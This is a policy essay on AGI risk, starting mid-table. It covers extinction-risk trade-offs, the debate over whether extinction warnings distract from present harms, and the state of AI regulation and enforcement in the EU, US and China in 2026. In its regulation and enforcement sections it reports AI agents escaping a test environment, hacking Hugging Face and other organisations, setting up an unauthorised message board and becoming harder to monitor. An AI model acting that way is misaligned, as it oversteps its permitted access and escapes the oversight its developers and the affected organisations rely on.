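| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% | 8% |

The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is below all three cut-offs in the last column, while their mean of 16.2% is below only the first. Two people who agree about both the danger and the economic benefits can therefore disagree about whether to build AGI. The highest acceptable yearly risk also depends on the size of the benefits, and falls from 1.7% to 0.017% if AI adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth each year, roughly what Acemoglu expects.

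Longer lives change the result because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose AI halves a death rate of 1% a year, and people discount future years by 1%. Expected life is then worth about 67 years (1/0.015) instead of 50 (1/0.02). People would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for that gain, whatever their value of θ. Jones also finds that medical progress greatly raises the acceptable risk.

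Some optimists add that superintelligence could protect people from nuclear war and engineered diseases. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found five speakers making versions of this argument. The argument can justify building AGI on grounds of survival alone only if AGI removes more existential risk than it creates. If AGI had a 5% chance of causing extinction, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction from other threats by more than 5 percentage points.

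### When to build superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped to make AI risk widely known, pursues the argument about longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will die anyway without much better medicine. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence let people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below

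1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This startling cut-off depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, the cut-off would be 83%. Both figures assume that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing, a far greater benefit than any yet measured. Someone who would not accept those odds might also reasonably object to a company accepting them on everyone's behalf.

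Waiting may make superintelligence safer, so a cut-off of 97% does not mean that developers should hurry. A year's delay would deny the benefits to the roughly 60 million people who die each year, or 0.75% of the population. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, that delay is still worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points (0.75% × 0.8). In Gan's model of racing laboratories, a shared rule adds 51 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, or about 16 points a year. On those figures, even people who care only about their own generation should want to wait. Bostrom suggests that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, although he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

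His conclusions would be very different if he counted future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian who values all possible future lives equally, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

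## Whether warnings about AGI distract from present harms

Many critics argue that warnings about extinction draw concern, money and legislative time away from people harmed by existing AI. If the critics are right, the warnings do damage now, even if they turn out to be true.

### The argument and its supporters

The argument that warnings about AGI distract from present harms spread in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues recount that a *Nature* editorial blamed doomsday talk for encouraging countries to compete over AI, weakening calls for regulation, and letting a few technology executives dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru pointed out that some people issuing the warnings were also investing heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, agreed that current problems deserved full attention, although Meta was developing AI itself.

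Warnings from former employees of AI companies revived the argument in September 2026. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

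Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) gives an example of a harm the public may be overlooking. That spring, according to CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot's output falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake only after military planes had taken off for an operation to board the ship.

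Warnings about AGI could distract from present harms even if everyone acts in good faith. People have limited attention and tend to worry about whatever others are worrying about, and the end of the world makes a more gripping story than a faulty report. The story may also suit AI companies. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) points out that extinction does not threaten a company's business model, because profits continue unless AI escapes control, and then they no longer matter. A company can therefore look responsible by funding research on future dangers while doing little about the harm it causes today.

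Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally:

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
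3. Therefore, it distracts from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that warnings about AGI distract from present harms. They ask whether each claimed effect is real, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings. Executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and their evidence dates from 2024 or earlier.

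The argument also combines separate claims about the public, funding and lawmakers. Voters could stay worried about deepfakes while foundations moved their money elsewhere, so evidence about one claim is of little use in judging the others.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the claim that warnings about AGI distract the public from present harms. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect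 the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted *p* values correct for this, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

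| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
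| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study supports the distraction argument. That fall was not quite statistically significant, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In every group, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

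A critic could reply that people can give every risk the highest rating but can't attend a protest about every one. On the five-point scale, belief in AI's capability for existential harm rose by 0.10 to 0.13 points more than belief in its capability for immediate harm, so the gap between the two narrowed slightly. The experiments also measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, which may differ from that of years of news coverage. The results are evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions, which decide on funding and regulation, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research.

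If the warnings used up people's concern, polls over time should have shown worry about present harms falling as worry about extinction grew. YouGov instead found that during 2025 more Americans became concerned about extinction and slightly more became very concerned about several other effects of AI, although fewer expected it to reduce jobs in their own industry. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs overall rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

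Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of September, after weeks of news about extinction warnings. It found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, almost the same as in March.

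These trends cannot rule out distraction, because better models and more news about AI could have increased both kinds of concern and hidden a small trade-off between them. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023. ChatGPT and the best-known extinction warnings both reached the public around then, so the poll cannot separate their effects. The share was 52% again in June 2026.

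The risks of AI may compete for attention mostly with other subjects rather than with each other. In a poll of 3,008 American voters taken around the start of June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Since so few voters prioritized AI at all, extinction warnings can hardly have displaced deepfakes from most voters' priorities.

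### Money and researchers

Funding for AI safety, much of it for work on the dangers of more capable systems, is growing quickly. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, lists 13 funders that gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals include a little double counting. More than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 but expects to give $250 million in 2026.

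The largest recent commitment to work on AI's effects on society is much smaller. The MacArthur Foundation says that it and nine other American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, to an initiative called Humanity AI. Its first round of grants totaled $18 million. The comparison is rough, because the coalition is only one source of money for work on present harms.

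A large funding gap does not show that AI safety took money from work on AI's present harms. That would be true only if donors would otherwise have spent the money on those harms. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, which recommends charities that work mainly on global health. If its AI safety grants displaced other spending, they probably displaced malaria nets more often than research on biased algorithms.

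Some groups that work on present harms received more money after the extinction warnings of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's grants to Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. These grants are evidence that the warnings did not quickly cut off the critics' funding, but the evidence is weak because the grants are few, and foundations plan months ahead and might have given even more without the warnings.

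The technology news site TNW cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy, enough to give away $37 billion a year at a 10% payout. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' own valuations. Donors whose wealth comes from AI might rather fund alignment research than a lawsuit on behalf of people their company had harmed. That could leave present harms underfunded even if no existing donor changed priorities.

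Researchers' time is also limited. Loi and colleagues worry that extinction research takes up so much alignment funding that work on how chatbots manipulate users' emotions is neglected. But the two fields overlap. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced faults including sycophancy, which can reinforce a distressed user's harmful beliefs today and could make a more capable system harder to supervise. Following individual researchers' careers would be a better test because it could show whether people who take up AI safety previously worked on present harms.

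### Lawmakers

The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is one of the better examples supporting the distraction argument. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt largely with catastrophic dangers, while the fourth covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness together. The government said existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this focus reasonable for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to other forums.

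Laws and executive orders give less support to the argument that warnings about AGI distract from present harms. President Biden's order on AI, issued the same week as the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, but it had passed no comparable law on frontier models.

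Influence can also work earlier, when politicians decide what to discuss. Loi and colleagues report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's AI forums. This shows that a funder concerned about existential risk had access to the process, but not that it changed the agenda. Only one of the nine forums was mainly about alignment and doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

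Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, studied how manifesto-style texts describe AI's future and argue that these stories could narrow the range of policies governments consider. Their evidence comes from the texts rather than from laws, so it identifies a possible influence without measuring it. Counting the laws that passed wouldn't measure it either, since nobody knows which other laws would have passed without the warnings.

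### Whether both can be priorities

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, published Loi and colleagues' paper as its official position. It takes both present and long-term risks seriously but thinks AGI receives "outsized attention" while capable models already need governing. It would rather assess AI's effects on people's rights, test chatbots' answers about elections, and investigate data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI.

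Loi and colleagues think the usual way of comparing the risks makes it impossible to balance them. They define longtermism as the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On that view, even a small chance of extinction outweighs any present harm, including a violation of human rights. They also describe a path like Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which rights violations weaken democracies, which leads to collapse. They think this path is about as plausible as misalignment but gets much less attention.

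The break-even figures that count only people now alive avoid the problem with longtermism, and by those figures AGI is still the greater risk for anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 1%. On a rights-based view, AGI need not be the lesser risk either, because killing everyone would violate everyone's right to life.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend evaluating a risk separately from its politics. AGI may be dangerous even if a company exaggerates the danger to impress investors. Exaggerating the danger could also backfire, since the September Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

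### Whether present harms delay action on AGI

Focusing on present harms can also distract from the risks of AGI. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, describes critics who want to push existential risk aside, or into the distant future, in favour of immediate risks. If AGI could arrive within a year or two, even a short delay in addressing existential risk might matter a great deal.

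There is little sign that talking about present harms makes the public less willing to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If so, talking about present harms could win support for AI regulation that extinction warnings cannot. But voters worried about their jobs might be satisfied with retraining programmes, which would do nothing to prevent loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment included a group that read only about immediate harms, and a similar design could test whether such news reduces concern about extinction. Their paper, however, concentrates on the effects of existential-risk headlines.

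Politicians have cited present or smaller-scale risks as a reason for caution about frontier rules. A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Newsom justified his 2024 veto partly by saying that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove just as disruptive. He also cited the burden on California's AI companies, which might have been enough by itself to prompt the veto. He signed a narrower law on frontier models a year later, so if the argument about smaller models delayed regulation, the delay was fairly short.

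Some policies address both present harms and the risks of AGI. Outside testing and compulsory incident reports could reveal a chatbot that encourages self-harm as well as an agent that escapes its test environment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Kasirzadeh does, that present harm is linked to existential risk, and the false report about the Chinese ship is an example of how the first might add to the second. Other policies involve a choice between the two. Removing prejudice from training data may make a hiring tool fairer but do little to stop a more capable model from seeking power, and a regulator with one team of engineers has to decide which problem they work on first.

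## Rules in force for present harms and for frontier models

Legislators have acted on both risks, but their laws regulate products more strictly than the development of new models. By December 2026, authorities in the EU, the United States or China could punish people for publishing fake sexual images, require companies to identify their chatbots as machines, and take some AI services off the market. They had much less power over a model that only its developer uses, and none of the main rules required a company to get permission before training a more capable one.

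### Laws aimed at present harms

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Act applies to the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, but not to the companies whose models generate them.

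The EU also targets the tools. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU's main AI law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. The newest ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, covers systems, such as "nudify" apps, that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The law took effect in January 2026, two months after a similar one in New York.

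Other rules aim to prevent deception. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies to disclose that their chatbots are not human, label deepfakes, and put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. China has required visible labels and hidden marks on such content since September 2025. These rules probably do little against fraud, because criminals who clone voices will not label their calls. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also quotes researchers who say that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a machine.

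The EU has been slower to regulate AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Its rules for these "high-risk" uses were due in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules on frontier models kept their original date. Practical problems explain this difference more simply than the argument that AGI distracts lawmakers from present harms, though it fits both. The Council of the EU (2026) refers to "implementation challenges", and the high-risk rules depend heavily on national regulators, many of which were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

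### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The duties depend largely on how many floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, it took to train the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass the lower threshold in seven hours and the higher one in 29 days.

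Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The Commission can therefore place a model below 10²⁵ operations in the higher tier because of its abilities or number of users.

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Those whose models pose a systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks of large-scale harm, along with cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear incidents.

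The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes, and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company might willingly pay 3% of turnover, about 11 days' revenue, to stay ahead of its competitors, but losing access to the European market would usually cost it much more.

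Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Of the European rules, this comes closest to a condition for stopping development, but the company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

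### Models that only their developer uses

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to a model that stays inside the company that made it. Such models matter because they are often the most capable. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out the arguments on both sides.

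The argument against coverage is that the Act's duties apply to general-purpose models that a developer places on the EU market. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, a company could spend years using a very powerful model to design its successor without having any duties under the Act.

Pistillo's argument for coverage has three steps:

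1. Companies rarely use a bare model. They build it into a system with tools and permissions, such as a programming agent.
2. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, including for its "own use in the Union".
3. When a developer puts its own model into such a system, the Act's preamble treats the model as being on the market, so the duties for models apply too.

The argument is strongest for a company whose engineers use an agent in a European office. It is weaker if all the agent's users work in California, though the Act also covers some systems whose output is used in the EU.

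The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, but Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow because the preamble distinguishes scientific research from research on products. Using an AI to help build a company's next commercial model would probably count as product research. The Act separately exempts research and testing before a system goes into service or on the market. The preamble would also exempt purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

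The question became practical when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. OpenAI's legal position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already public, because a developer's duties for a model on the market last for its whole life. But an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The EU's authority is therefore least certain over the kind of model most likely to become AGI.

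### State laws and the federal government

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the leading American law on frontier models. It drew on a report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote for the state after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design and disclose their own safety measures and others would check the disclosures.

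SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model before releasing it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 expressly covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from models they use themselves, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

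According to a California Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in within an hour.

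The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* sees this flexibility as a strength because it avoids technical rules that might soon be outdated. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Both points are fair. Disclosure is a sensible way to learn about a fast-changing technology, but only if someone can check whether the disclosures are true.

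New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and presents mandatory transparency as the right place to start.

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025. Attempts to override state laws have so far failed or had limited effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States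 Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal act would override state rules on model development for three years. Whether development would then be less regulated depends on the federal rules that replaced them. The Take It Down Act is federal, so it does not face the same risk. US rules on AGI development are therefore less secure than at least some of the rules on present harms.

### What the rules allow authorities to do

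China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for illegal content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research and products that the public cannot use, but the Chinese government might still be able to stop a dangerous project because it has many other ways to put pressure on a company.

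| Rule | What triggers it | Main requirements | Maximum penalty | Deployed models or development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | General-purpose model on the EU market, usually above 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training material | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Mainly deployed models |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | As above; withdrawal from the market | Both, but disputed for internal models |
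| EU AI Act, labelling | Chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | Tell users, label or mark content | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Deployed models |
| EU AI Act, bans | Nine practices, including "nudify" apps | Do not sell or use such systems | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Deployed models |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and internal risks | $1 million per violation | Both |
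| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Both |
| China's generative AI measures | Services for the public in mainland China | Control illegal content; security assessment and registration for some | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Deployed models |
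| China's labelling rules | AI-generated content online | Visible labels and hidden marks | Penalties under other laws | Deployed models |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent | Platforms remove images within 48 hours | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child | Use of deployed models |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Disclosure, suicide procedure, breaks for children | $1,000 per violation or actual losses | Deployed models |

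For AGI, the most important limit of California's SB 53 is that the state cannot use it to block a release or halt a training run. The law gives the state information about models before release, but the state can only seek a fine if a company breaks its disclosure duties or its own framework. A company could therefore report a serious internal risk, comply fully with the law and still go ahead with training or release.

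The EU has more power. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their sale. It can also order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and complying might mean pausing work on a model. But its clearest sanction, removal from the European market, is a weak threat against a company that wants a model mainly for its own research, and it would not prevent an American company from continuing to train the model in the US.

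Ordinary laws against hacking and negligence also apply inside AI laboratories, but they mostly take effect after someone has been harmed, which is tolerable for fraud but useless after an extinction. AGI development is partly regulated in the EU and a few American states, because authorities there can demand information about it. It remains largely unregulated if regulation requires that someone have a clear legal power to stop it before release.

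### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

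The Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during the summer. Constantin writes that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them inadequate and made formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

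*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions. It asked about the number of incidents, their effects on the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission is therefore asking about OpenAI's safeguards, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to examine. A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's powers, however, and an open letter described by Uuk urges it to be ready to use the others, up to fines and removal from the market.

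The letter also points out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, but only 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting in October on loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

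California's law worked less well in its first serious test. Developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

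It is debatable whether the attack met any of the definitions. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds it far from clear whether the incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois would require disclosure of such a breach. But if the official's reading is right, 700 agents can attack another company without their developer having to tell the state. A reporting law is most useful when it covers near misses, because if regulators learn of a danger only after people have died, they are too late to prevent the first disaster.

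Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the original, SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. That might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it noticed them, and earlier detection would have helped more.

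*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, improve its ability to evaluate models, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The report still describes the law as an important first step because it produces evidence for later rules. The public will see only part of that evidence, since the law keeps individual incident reports out of public records. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

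There is even less evidence about whether the laws on present harms work. The FBI and IWF figures for 2025 predate the requirement that platforms remove images within 48 hours and the EU's ban on "nudify" apps. Even if later figures fall, researchers would have to separate the laws' effects from changes in reporting and in the tools.

### Company frameworks and embedded evaluators

Because the law leaves so much to developers, their voluntary commitments still matter and can sometimes slow a company down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). No regulator ordered the pause. OpenAI had set the threshold, judged that the model had reached it, and decided when to resume. The pause was brief, and OpenAI released Astra the next month.

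Other commitments have weakened. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading AI companies, recently warned that many of them were quietly retreating from safety promises.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine their work more closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would have access similar to Anthropic employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

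These arrangements could reveal problems that a short investigation would miss. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days, while someone already working inside OpenAI might have noticed the unauthorised message board in May. But readers of a redacted report cannot easily judge how much the missing material matters. A delay of even a few months could also be serious if capabilities are improving as quickly as METR's own study of Anthropic suggests.

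Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for public agencies that can restrict a bank's business. If METR finds a dangerous model, it can warn Anthropic and publish its findings, subject to redactions, but it cannot make the company stop.

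## Proposals for regulating the race to AGI

In one week of September 2026, several people who build the most capable models called for slower development. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay called "An Alien Mind" that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). By then, OpenAI's AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years, and thinks OpenAI should hold back its own models if necessary but cannot make the industry safe by itself, according to a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), also titled *An Alien Mind*.

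Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He left a company that was about to sell shares to the public, which suggests he was sincere, but his resignation is weak evidence about the danger itself.

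Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. In June he had asked for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Now he also wanted companies to slow the growth of capabilities.

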